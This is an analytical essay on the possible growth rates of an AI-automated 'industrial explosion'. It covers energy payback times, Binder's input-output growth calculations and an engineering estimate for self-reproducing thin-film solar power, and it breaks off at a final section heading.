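A commenter on LessWrong argued that the doubling times in *The Industrial Explosion* were too short for a factory that runs on solar power. The commenter cited a review that put the energy payback time of solar panels at one to four years, and concluded that such a factory would need at least a year to reproduce. Wind turbines, which had a payback time of about half a year in one Brazilian study, would allow somewhat faster reproduction. Storage would add to the energy required, because aluminium smelters and chip factories cannot simply stop at night.

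A doubling time of "at least a year" is slightly too long, because new panels start producing energy before the payback period ends. If all the energy went into making more panels, a payback time of one year would allow a doubling in about eight months. With a payback time of four years, the fastest possible growth would be 28% a year, just below the threshold for explosive growth. If only half the energy went into making panels, growth could reach at most 65% a year with a one-year payback time and 13% with a four-year one. The objection is therefore serious for panels with a four-year payback time, but much less so for the best panels.

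Another commenter reached a similar result for industry as a whole, using weights instead of money. Making a kilogram of equipment takes about 100 MJ, and a kilogram of equipment handles between 1 and 10 watts. At those rates, industry would take between four months and three years to process enough energy to replace itself. The commenter summarised this as several months to a year, which is the optimistic end of the range, and added that thin-film solar panels could be quicker because much of the energy used to make an ordinary panel goes into its glass.

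Defenders of the paper replied that fusion might outperform solar, and that nothing in physics requires a panel to take a year to generate the energy used to make it. Duckweed, a floating plant that also lives on sunlight, can double in a day or two. The original commenter mostly agreed, but pointed out that panels are already fairly close to their maximum efficiency. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from using less energy to make each panel, while keeping it strong enough to withstand a windstorm.

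Duckweed may be a poor guide in any case, because it takes carbon dioxide from the air and dissolved nutrients from water, whereas industry has to break up rock to get its metals and silicon. Growth is even easier for animals, which eat compounds that other organisms have already made. The commenter who calculated by weight puts the energy needed to grow an animal at around 1 MJ per kilogram, a hundredth of the figure for machines. This considerably weakens the comparison with fruit flies, but not the estimate of about a year, which doesn't rely on biology.

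### Saving, waiting and choosing

In the same discussion, one author conceded that the estimates assume the economy reinvests everything it makes. Today it reinvests about 20%. At that rate, doublings would take five times as long, so an economy that could have doubled every year would grow by about 15% a year. To grow by 30% a year, it would have to reinvest about 38%. This gap is probably bigger than the one the commenters found in the energy accounts, and a real economy would face both.

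Slow construction is another difficulty. One commenter noted that a new mine typically takes more than a decade to go from exploration to a feasibility decision, and over four more years to plan and build. The author replied that a three-year building time would not prevent the economy from doubling every year, because it could start building eight times as many mines as it needed at the time. This is correct, and it applies to power stations too, but building that far ahead would take up much more of the economy's output. If power stations would take 5% of output with no delay, they would take 40% with a three-year delay at that growth rate.

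Other critics doubt that any of this will happen. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The same is true of Davidson and Hadshar's analysis. They give no probabilities and accept that people may choose to stop at any stage. A commenter on the forum's copy of *The Industrial Explosion* called its claims "super unlikely" and offered to bet against them.

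Binder argues in the interview that competition makes restraint unstable, because a country that held back would fall behind one that did not. That is a fair reason to expect governments to want the growth, but a weaker reason to expect them to get it quickly, since they would still need working robots, and a shortage of parts currently limits how many can be built. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, caps production of humanoid robots at about 500,000 a year, some 30 times current output. At one kilowatt each, 500,000 robots would need half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

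Power would matter sooner if robot production grew rapidly. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the world's car factories, if converted, might produce 100 million to 1 billion robots a year. A billion robots using one kilowatt each would need 1 TW, nearly a third of the world's current electricity use and about 15 times the average power added by new solar panels in 2025.

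## Growth rates calculated from input-output tables

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of roughly annual doubling left out the power stations, grids and mines that supply factories. Binder includes them in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), where he calculates how fast the whole American industrial system could copy itself if machines did all the work. He uses input-output tables, official statistics that show how much each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. American military planners then adopted the method to study how quickly industry could rearm.

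### From tables to a growth rate

The most recent detailed US tables cover 2017 and track 402 industries, of which Binder uses 398. He arranges the data in three matrices, square tables with a row for each product and a column for each industry. Matrix A gives the goods an industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. Matrix B gives the buildings and equipment it holds per dollar of annual output. Matrix D gives how much of that stock it must replace each year, typically 10–20% for equipment and 2–4% for structures. Binder also adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and publicly owned power companies to the $27 trillion of private capital in the official accounts, because private industry depends on them.

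An industry's output can go to other industries, to replacements for worn-out capital, to new capital, to households or abroad. Binder sets the last two to zero, so the economy consumes nothing and trades with nobody. If x is the list of all the industries' outputs and every industry grows at the same rate g, the accounts balance when

x − Ax − Dx = g B x

The left side is the output that remains after the economy has supplied and repaired its factories. The right side is the new capital it needs to grow at rate g. Only one value of g allows a mix of outputs in which no industry produces a negative amount. This value, an eigenvalue in mathematical terms, is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy with given production methods can grow if it reinvests all its output. At any faster rate, the economy would need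 more of some product than it made.

The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves this rate. Restaurants and toy makers shrink to nothing unless some factory buys from them. Construction rises from 4.7% of US output to about a fifth, and machinery from 1.1% to 17%.

The calculation so far leaves out workers, which amounts to assuming that labour is free. To include its cost, Binder adds two industries, robots and computing, and makes every other industry buy from them in proportion to its wage bill. He assumes that a $30,000 robot working round the clock does the work of about four people. Servers in data centres do the cognitive work. Each server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, and replaces about 130 workers. A robot draws about one kilowatt and a server about twelve.

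### An economy with two industries

A much smaller example shows how energy enters the calculation. Suppose an economy makes only energy and machines. Making $1 of machines takes 20 cents of energy. For every $1 of annual output, a machine factory needs $1 of machines and an energy company needs $5 of machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year, and nobody consumes anything.

If the factories make $100 of machines a year, they use $20 of energy. The factories then hold $100 of machines and the energy companies another $100, for a total of $200. Replacing worn-out machines takes $20 of the year's production, which leaves $80 to add to a stock of $200. The economy can therefore grow at 0.40 per year, or 49% a year. The general formula for this economy is

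g = 1 ÷ (k + a × e) − d

where k is the machines a factory needs per dollar of annual output, a is the energy used to make a dollar of machines, e is the machines an energy company needs per dollar of annual output, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year.

Energy accounts for only a sixth of sales in this economy, but producing it takes half of all the machines. If energy were free, the growth rate would be 0.90. If energy companies needed $10 of machines per dollar of sales instead of $5, the growth rate would fall to 0.23, or 26% a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth. An industry with a small share of sales can therefore largely determine how fast the economy grows if it needs enough capital.

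### Results for the United States

Binder's 398 industries could grow at 0.85 per year if labour were free and every plant ran round the clock apart from realistic downtime. He calls running plants this way "emergency" use of capacity, because factories do it in wartime. The table shows how the rate falls as he adds costs, along with the results for plants that keep today's working hours and for plants that never stop.

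| Cost included | Today's working hours | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Extraction needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The main results are the growth rates of 0.59 and 0.32 per year in the emergency column. At 0.59, output grows by 80% a year and doubles in 1.2 years. At 0.32, it grows by 38% a year and doubles in 2.2 years. The final figure, 0.23, assumes today's working hours and is equivalent to 26% a year, so the economy would fall slightly short of explosive growth even if every job were automated.

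The cost of robots and computing matters more than Binder sometimes suggests. In his own calculation, a tenfold increase in that cost lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46, though he writes in his August 2026 article that even an increase of that size would not significantly affect growth. Such an increase is plausible, since Erdil and Besiroglu's figures gave $37,500 per worker replaced, compared with about $3,300 from Binder's server figures. Much of the gap arises because Binder's servers run all year, while the people they replace work 2,000 hours a year.

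Extraction needs more capital as companies use up the best deposits, and the growth rate is much more sensitive to this in energy than in metals. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75, whereas the same increase for oil and gas would lower it to 0.23. Binder assumes that all extraction will need twice as much capital, and he intends this to cover a switch from fossil fuels to renewable power as well. That increase looks too small, because when he models the switch directly, with solar panels and batteries or with nuclear plants, he gets rates of 0.45 to 0.50 before accounting for construction lags, compared with 0.70 in the table.

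Construction lags slow growth because the materials in an unfinished plant produce nothing. If the economy grows at rate g and a plant takes τ years to start producing, the economy is e^(gτ) times larger when the plant opens than when its materials were used. Building the plant therefore takes e^(gτ) times as large a share of output as it would with no lag. In the two-industry example, a one-year lag on all machines would lower the growth rate from 0.40 to 0.28. The relevant lag is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. Binder assumes lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which implies that a typical structure takes about a year to build. If the lag for structures were two years, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.48 before any allowance for depletion.

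For consumption, Binder uses a standard formula from the economist Frank Ramsey's work on how much a society should save:

growth after consumption = (maximum growth − ρ) ÷ θ

The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value consumption a year from now than consumption today. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The rates in the last two rows of the table fit a ρ of 0.10 and a θ of 1.5. With those values, an economy capable of growing at 0.59 per year would reinvest a little over half of what it could, far more than any country reinvests now.

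### Getting to the fastest-growing mix

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The present one makes too many haircuts and too few machine tools, and in the second part of the series Binder works out how long the change would take. A simple formula gives a rough answer. Suppose investors put a share f of the economy's output into a fully automated sector every year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. If the capital stock is worth κ years of output, total output doubles after

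t = ln(1 + gκ ÷ f) ÷ g

years. Investing 13% of GDP, about what the United States spends on physical capital now, would double output in about five years. Investing only 0.1% would still do it in about twelve. The share invested matters little because the automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. The rate g matters much more.

Binder's fuller model has 71 industries and a planner who chooses what to build without letting consumption fall below its present level. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, since the United States makes little of either compared with what fast growth would need. Utilities grow most slowly of the industries that growth depends on. They are already large, so the planner has little spare output to redirect towards them, and expanding them takes a lot of capital.

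In emergency conditions with no construction lag, utilities output first doubles after 2.4 years. With a half-year lag and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. With a one-year lag and 30% saved, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain, because growth is then limited by how fast the machinery industries can expand. Scrapping shops and offices for their parts shortens the doubling time by a few months at most, since people still use most of the existing stock and much of the rest is housing.

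These times are for an economy whose new power stations use the same mix of fuels as today's. If 13% of output is invested and the capital stock is worth three years of output, the simple formula gives a doubling time for total output of 3.7 years when g is 0.79 and 5.2 years when g is 0.48, Binder's estimate for an economy that runs on solar power. Solar power would delay the first doubling by about a year and a half, and the delay would grow with each later doubling if g stayed constant in each case.

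### Better methods

In the third part, Binder drops the assumption that factories keep using today's methods, which companies chose when workers were expensive. Removing offices, staff services and everything else that exists for human workers raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, with construction lags included. Bringing average plants closer to the best ones, building cheaper equipment and using more robots per machine raises it to between 1.28 and 1.41. Binder trusts the first step most. The others depend on rough parameters, especially the switch to cheaper, less durable equipment.

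He also lets his model choose production methods from the 1947, 1963, 1972 and 1987 tables for the 97 industries whose products he can compare with those of 2017. America's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers replaced workers with machines and so needed more capital per tonne of steel. When the model can choose freely among the old methods and most of the other improvements are included, the rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 per year. His central range is 1 to 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

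Construction lags limit these gains. With a half-year lag on everything, an economy that could grow at 1 per year without lags grows at 0.70. Doubling the productivity of its capital raises the rate only to 1.13. A larger problem here is that nearly all the improvements concern labour and equipment, while the energy still comes from the same sources as in the tables. Binder did not recalculate the effect of resource depletion for the new methods.

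### Energy as the slowest industry

In the fourth part, Binder changes the energy source for the economy from which he removed offices and staff services. With today's energy sources, its maximum growth rate is 1.15 per year. If every industry ran on electricity from large solar farms, the rate would be 0.48. If energy were free, it would be about 1.5.

The inverse of a growth rate is the time the economy needs to produce enough to copy itself. This time is about 0.67 years with free energy, 0.87 years with today's energy sources, and 2.1 years with solar power. Energy therefore accounts for about a quarter of the copying time with today's sources and two-thirds with solar power.

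Binder also calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long the industry takes to produce the amount of its own product needed to expand it, including what its suppliers use. Expanding steelmaking, for example, takes steel for the furnaces, for the machines that make the furnaces, and so on. No economy can grow faster than 1 divided by the longest payback time of any industry it relies on.

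| Industry | Payback today (days) | Payback with solar (days) | Growth limit today (per year) | Growth limit with solar (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power generation | 30 | 572 | 12 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 | 13 | 13 |
| Machine shops | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Material handling equipment | 17 | 17 | 22 | 22 |
| Computing | 10 | 10 | 36 | 36 |
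| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 | 9.0 | 89 |
| **Whole economy** | | | **1.15** | **0.48** |

Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time of any industry today. Binder takes this as a sign that energy is already the tightest bottleneck, which seems to overstate the case. The growth limit implied by that payback time, 9.0 per year, is about eight times the rate at which the economy could grow. At present no single industry comes close to determining the growth rate, and making energy free would raise it by less than a third.

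In the solar economy, power generation caps growth at 0.64, so output could grow by at most 90% a year even if all other industries could expand instantly. The payback time in power generation rises 19-fold, from a month to 1.6 years, for two reasons. First, builders of power stations use little electricity today. Diesel moves the materials and coal makes the steel, so most of the energy used in construction counts as the product of other industries. Once everything runs on electricity, all of that energy has to come from the power industry. Second, a gas plant buys most of its energy as fuel while it runs, whereas the owner of a solar farm buys decades of energy at the start. This is a small burden in an economy growing at 3% a year, but an economy that doubles every year has to supply the materials for a solar farm when it is a small fraction of its later size.

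The whole economy grows more slowly than its slowest industry would allow, because each industry has to supply the others as well as itself. In the two-industry example, energy and machines each have a payback time of 1.25 years, which would permit growth at 0.8 per year, but the economy grows at only 0.4. The same effect lowers the solar economy's growth rate from 0.64 to 0.48.

### The solar economy after consumption

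Binder gives no growth rate for a solar economy in which people also consume, but one can be calculated from his consumption rule. With the same ρ and θ as before, the maximum rate of 0.48 per year falls to 0.25, or annual growth of 29%, just below the 30% threshold. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his published rates; he does not report them himself.

| Energy supply | Maximum rate (per year) | Rate after consumption (per year) | Annual growth |
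|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 1.5 | 0.93 | 154% |
| Today's sources | 1.15 | 0.70 | 101% |
| Solar | 0.48 | 0.25 | 29% |
| Solar, with construction lags | 0.42 | 0.21 | 24% |

The last row accounts for construction lags, which the maximum rates in the fourth part appear to leave out. About half of the capital in a fast-growing economy is structures and half is equipment, so the lags that Binder assumes average about 0.3 years. A lag of that length lowers his rate of 0.70 in the first results table to 0.59, which matches his own result, and lowers 0.48 to 0.42. An economy growing at 0.42 doubles every 20 months, which fits Binder's remark that electrification would bring doubling times closer to two years than one.

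A gap of one percentage point means little, because the result depends on how people weigh present against future consumption. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose average value for θ was 1.35, which would give the solar economy growth of about 33% a year before lags. A θ of 2, the top of the range he considers, would give 21%. Keeping θ at 1.5 but lowering the discount rate to 2% would give 36%. If the economy instead reinvested half of what it could, growth would be 27%. A fully automated economy that ran on today's solar panels would grow at around the threshold, and one that ran on today's energy sources could grow several times faster.

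Including batteries could make the calculated growth rate much lower. Binder models the power industry here as solar farms and does not mention storage, although a steel mill has to run at night. In the first part of the series, adding four hours of batteries cut the growth rate of a solar economy from 0.61 to 0.37. Adding batteries at a similar cost here would lower the growth rate from 0.48 to around 0.3, and growth after consumption to about 14% a year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, and added that batteries can be expensive.

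The two solar rates without batteries, 0.61 and 0.48, are also hard to reconcile. The economy in the fourth part builds no offices, so it should grow faster than the one in the first part. Different assumptions about panel costs might explain the difference, or the 0.48 might already include storage, in which case the figures in the table need no further reduction for it.

### How far to trust the calculation

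Economic theory supports the general conclusion. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production so that machines can copy themselves would dramatically raise the growth rate, even without automating research. Binder's specific figures have had much less scrutiny. He published them in a series of LessWrong posts, not in a peer-reviewed journal, and says he wrote the appendices, which contain most of the method, with heavy help from AI. In May 2026 he revised the robot and computing figures, which moderately lowered his growth rates. The official tables are public, so other researchers could check his work.

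Using American data probably does not distort the results much. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data and, after dropping Ireland and Britain because their figures were unreliable, found an average of 0.54 per year. Germany had the lowest rate, at 0.39, and France the highest, at 0.68. The United States also had a rate of 0.54 in this data, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. He could not find reliable figures for China, which makes most of the world's solar panels, but expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

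The American tables list 398 industries but are less precise than that suggests, because data on capital exist for only about 70 broad groups and each industry is assigned its group's average. The tables also measure everything in dollars, which track physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours well as long as prices stay roughly at their 2017 levels, and Binder does not expect prices to do so.

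Fixed production methods bias the solar result in both directions. Companies in the model don't save energy when it becomes scarce. If they could halve the energy they use per unit of output, the copying times above suggest that the solar economy's maximum rate would rise from 0.48 to about 0.7, and growth after consumption would be well above 30%. Cheaper panels would also raise growth, and solar costs are still falling. But the model's 3:1 ratio for replacing fuel with electricity is probably too favorable for heavy industry, which would make the calculated growth too high.

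The method assumes full automation, so it cannot show how likely that is. Binder argues that a few tasks that only humans can do would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Jones and Tonetti think such weak links would slow growth far more. Binder's argument is reasonable over a decade or two, if the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs and live near them.

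The model also has a planner who directs all investment with perfect foresight. Real investors would have to guess which machines to build, and they would need permission to build them. Binder's fastest cases assume that regulation takes no time and that builders match the quickest projects so far. His main results allow about a year to build a structure, which is realistic for a factory, but high-voltage lines and large power stations take much longer. In the model, such delays would lengthen the lag on structures, which cuts growth sharply, as shown above.

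Another commenter thought that producing cutting-edge chips would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is so complex and its lead times so long. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. His argument holds for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but it is weaker for the first few years, when most of the chip factories would still be under construction. He acknowledged that he had not investigated chips in detail and that one of his broader industries could contain a hidden bottleneck. In the fourth part he was more cautious, writing that robots, vehicles and silicon chips might plausibly limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer.

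## Engineering estimates of solar power that reproduces itself

In Binder's tables, solar power slows growth because today's panels take a long time to return the energy used to make them. They weren't designed to return it quickly, and most of their mass is there so that they can survive decades outdoors. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (June 2026), Binder estimates that a solar power system could double every 16 days if engineers designed it to reproduce quickly and robots did the work.

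### Why payback time limits growth

Suppose a power system delivers an average power P and has an energy payback time of T years. Adding one watt of output then takes as much energy as one watt delivers in T years. A system growing at a continuous rate g adds gP watts a year, which takes gPT of its output. It cannot spend more than it produces, so

gPT ≤ P, and therefore g ≤ 1/T.

An energy payback time of one year caps growth at a continuous rate of 1 per year (172% a year), and a payback time of ten days caps it at 36.5 per year. The cap applies only to a system powered entirely by its own output. Solar power can grow faster while it is small, because its factories can draw on coal and gas plants, but it can't do so once the world runs on solar power.

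The same limit matters for climate policy. J.M. Pearce argued in 2009, according to No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012), that clean technologies must grow more slowly than the inverse of their payback time to keep cutting emissions. *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth* (Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi, 2010) makes the same point about fleets of plants, which can look like net consumers of energy if they grow too fast, even when every plant is a good investment. The paper also identifies a lower growth rate at which a fleet yields the most net energy.

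That best rate can be close to the cap. In the simplest case, a fleet that starts with output P and grows at rate g, with payback time T, delivers P × e^(gt) × (1 − gT) to other users after t years. This is largest when g = 1/T − 1/t. With a payback time of one year and a ten-year horizon, the best rate is 0.9 per year. The fleet would use 90% of its energy to expand, but after ten years it would deliver about 80 times as much to other users as a fleet that had grown by 30% a year.

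### Payback times of today's panels

Silicon solar systems take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them. The *Photovoltaics Report* from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, gives 1.1 years for a system made in Europe and installed in the north of the continent, and 0.9 years for one installed in the south. Even if all of that energy went into making more systems, capacity could grow by at most about 150% a year in the north and 200% in the south. Manufacturers cut the silicon in each watt of capacity from about 16 grams in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024.

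The data behind such estimates are fairly good. *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026), written for the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, combines 83 assessments of factories along the silicon supply chain. The factories represent about 29% of the world's capacity to purify silicon, but only 7% of its capacity to make cells and 9% of its capacity to make finished panels. The assessments come from French tenders that reward low-carbon production, so the sample may be cleaner than the industry as a whole. On the other hand, some of the data already lag behind the best products on sale.

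A payback time of one year depends on the accounting method, though. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) uses the primary-energy convention described earlier, which compares panels with fuel-burning power stations. An economy that runs entirely on solar panels has no such stations, so the relevant comparison is between the electricity the panel factories use and the electricity the panels deliver.

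An example shows how much this can matter. One kilowatt of panels on a typical European roof generates 976 kilowatt-hours a year, a figure given in pv magazine's *IEA-PVPS releases fact sheet on environmental life cycle assessment of PV Systems* (2024). If power stations turn a third of their fuel into electricity, the panels earn a credit of 2,928 kilowatt-hours of primary energy. A payback time of one year then means that making the system took 2,928 kilowatt-hours of primary energy. The payback time in delivered electricity depends on what the factories did with that energy:

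- If they used all of it as electricity from the grid, they used 976 kilowatt-hours, and the payback time is still one year.
- If they burned all of it for heat, and electricity had to replace that heat one for one, the payback time is three years.

Real factories use both fuel and electricity, so the answer lies somewhere in between. Binder used a different method, based on the input-output tables, and his figure of 572 days (1.6 years) also falls within this range.

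None of these payback times rules out growth of 30% a year. Growing that fast would take 26% of the system's energy output with a payback time of one year, 41% with 1.6 years and 79% with three years. Giving up 79% would leave an economy little energy for its factories, so it matters how the energy is counted.

### A solar panel made of plastic film

Binder's design saves energy mainly by using less material. Most materials take similar amounts of energy per kilogram to produce, within a factor of ten or so, but layer thickness can vary far more. He therefore makes every layer as thin as it can be and still work for one year.

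The panel is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples, much as farmers lay plastic mulch. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One layer captures visible light, and the other captures the near-infrared light that passes through. The whole panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre. The silicon alone in a present-day panel, at 2 grams per watt and around 21% efficiency, weighs about four times as much.

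Making a square metre of this film would take about 4.1 MJ with today's industrial processes. Plastic sheets account for nearly half of that, thin coatings of aluminium oxide, which keep moisture out, for 29%, and the perovskite for only 7%. Binder assumes that the film turns 25% of sunlight into electricity and sits in a sunny place that receives 200 watts per square metre on average, day and night. After losses from dust and heat, it would deliver 40 watts per square metre, so the film by itself would generate as much energy as it took to make in little more than a day.

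The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the panel. Copper cables gather the current, and a converter raises its voltage. An overhead line carries the power on bare aluminium wires hung from steel towers. Iron-air batteries store power for the night. Charging turns iron oxide into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust again. Binder chose this type of battery because the iron ore takes almost no energy to produce. Each megajoule of storage takes 3.8 MJ to build, and the largest part of that is the first charge, some of which the battery never releases.

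The table shows the energy needed for each watt of steady power delivered 1,000 kilometres away.

| Part of the system | Energy to build (MJ per watt) | Days of output to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **0.90** | **10.4** |

The table includes about 50% more film than a system without losses would need, because the battery returns only about 55% of the electricity put into it. The table probably overstates the energy needed to make the metals, because Binder's figures for them include the fuel that power stations burn. He also assumes no improvement in industrial processes. If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would be 3.4 days.

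### From a ten-day payback to a 16-day doubling

A payback time of 10.4 days caps growth at 365 ÷ 10.4, or 35 per year. Binder then corrects for time lost in the supply chain and for the energy used to build factories.

| What the calculation includes | Growth limit (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and installation | 35 | 7 days |
| Materials, installation and supply-chain lags | 29 | 9 days |
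| Materials, installation and factories | 20 | 13 days |
| All of these, plus the time to build the factories | 16 | 16 days |

**Lags.** Factories use energy on components some days before the finished system delivers power. In Binder's supply chain this delay averages 2.4 days, mostly because a new solar field must be installed and then produces nothing until sunrise. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but those metals account for only about 4% of the energy. As with the construction lags described earlier, a delay of τ raises the effective energy input by a factor of e^(gτ). At this growth rate, a 2.4-day delay raises it by about a fifth.

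Solar power that reproduces itself also needs smelters and workshops, which take energy to build. Today a smelter runs for decades, so the energy used to build it adds little to the energy needed per tonne of metal. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have produced little. Binder measures this with a breakeven time, which is how long a plant must run before the energy that has gone into its output equals the energy used to build it. His example is an aluminium smelting cell that takes 2.6 terajoules to build. It makes 810 tonnes a year, which take about 62 terajoules, so it breaks even after 16 days.

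Adding up 36 such processes gives

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g

where g is the growth rate per day. Faster growth lengthens the payback time because it leaves the factories younger. The growth rate must also equal one divided by the payback time, and the only rate that satisfies both conditions is 0.054 per day, or 20 per year. The payback time is then 18.7 days. The table shows the processes that contribute most at that growth rate.

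| Process | Direct energy (days) | Breakeven time (days) | Energy to build the plant (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 3.0 | 16 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.4 | 78 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Making silicon power switches | 0.1 | 151 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.4 | 21 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Nickel refining | 0.4 | 12 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **All 36 processes** | **10.4** | **15** | **8.3** | **18.7** |

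Aluminium smelting makes up 29% of the total, mostly for the wires of the transmission line. The silicon switches account for very little energy, but the factories that make them are elaborate enough to matter. Making and cooling the batteries adds about 1.3 days, not counting the nickel, most of which goes into them.

### Distance and delay

Because wires and towers cost so much energy, the result depends heavily on how far the power has to travel.

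| Distance | Payback with batteries (days) | Payback without batteries (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 km | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 500 km | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 km | 10.4 | 12.3 |
| 3,000 km | 28.4 | 43.1 |

Batteries become worthwhile when the transmission line is between 500 and 1,000 kilometres long. Without them, a line carries no power at night and peaks at noon, so it needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium to deliver the same average power. An economy could avoid most of this extra aluminium by moving its smelters to the desert. With both corrections, a system with batteries beside its customers could double in 10 days instead of 16.

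Delay matters less than the 16-day figure might suggest. Binder adds a waiting time to every link in the supply chain for transport, loading and storage. Energy passes through two or three such links before it reaches a finished power system. Even with 12 days of waiting at each link, all four of his main designs can double within about a month.

Most supply chains take far longer than twelve days per link, so the next table applies his formula to longer delays between spending energy and receiving power. It assumes that builders replace the film system every year and that all the energy goes into expansion. The last column repeats the calculation for a silicon system that does not wear out and has a payback time of one year.

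| Average delay | Doubling time of the film system | Doubling time of today's silicon system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 days | 9 months |
| 3 months | 6 weeks | 10 months |
| 1 year | 3.4 months | 15 months |
| 2 years | 6 months | 20 months |
| 5 years | 13 months | 2.6 years |

A silicon system with a five-year delay could grow by at most about 30% a year, even if it used all its energy to expand. The film system would slow to that rate only if the average delay reached about 13 years. A short payback time is therefore most valuable as protection against delay, because the builders tie up little energy while they wait.

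### How much of the design exists

The panel, the battery and the factories all go beyond what industry has demonstrated, to different degrees.

Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them at scale. Binder expects 22% to 25% for whole panels and uses the top of that range. Perovskites also break down in moisture, heat and strong light. He offers no field evidence that this film can survive a year outdoors, and his energy figure for the moisture barrier assumes a faster coating method than the one manufacturers of flexible electronics now use. If the barrier took ten times as much energy as he assumes, the energy payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 15. Other researchers have little new factory data to check his estimates against. Götz and colleagues did not substantially update their older figures for panels that combine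 perovskite with silicon.

The battery has a similar gap. It uses a catalyst made of iron, nitrogen and carbon to draw oxygen from the air, and experiments have shown that this catalyst lasts for hundreds of hours, well short of a year (8,760 hours). Binder calls the catalyst's durability the biggest open assumption in the storage design. He says simpler catalysts would work but would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

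Short film and battery lifetimes add little to the energy the system needs. A fleet growing at 16 per year is so young that only about one panel in ten million would be more than a year old. If the film failed after a month, replacing it would raise the energy needed to build and maintain the system by about 6%, and replacing every battery after 500 hours would add about 13%. At slower growth, replacement takes a larger share of this energy, but the total stays modest. A fleet growing by 30% a year with both of these short lifetimes would use about 18% of its output for replacement and expansion, before counting the factories. A silicon system with an energy payback time of one year would use 26%. However, the robots would have to re-lay the fields every month, and Binder's calculation treats their labour as abundant.

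If iron-air batteries did not work, lithium-ion batteries could replace them, though Binder says lithium-ion batteries take about ten times as much material per unit of energy stored. If they also took ten times the energy to make, the payback time would rise to about four weeks. The design stores only enough energy for one night (his figures imply about 12 hours of average output), so a few cloudy days would shut down a smelter that depended on a single solar field. Each extra day of storage would add about four days to the payback time.

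The assumptions about factories are harder to test. Binder used the AI model Claude to design the lightest plant that could do each job for a year and to estimate how long each would take to build. The estimates were two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest, because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. He compared the ten most important plants with today's industries. Measured by breakeven time, most were one to six times lighter, but the trucks were 19 times lighter because he assumes they run around the clock.

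When Binder repeated the calculation with the amount of capital that American industry uses today, the growth limit fell to 7.8 per year, a doubling every 32 days. This is probably the paper's most useful check because it does not depend on an AI model's sketches of factories, though it still relies on his bill of materials for the film, the lines and the batteries.

Only a very large error in the energy estimates for those materials would change the answer about 30% growth. If every component took ten times as much energy as Binder estimates, growth could still reach 3.5 per year before the corrections for lags and factories. The estimated payback time would have to be about 130 times too short for the cap to fall to 30% a year.

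### Why 16 days is a limit and not a forecast

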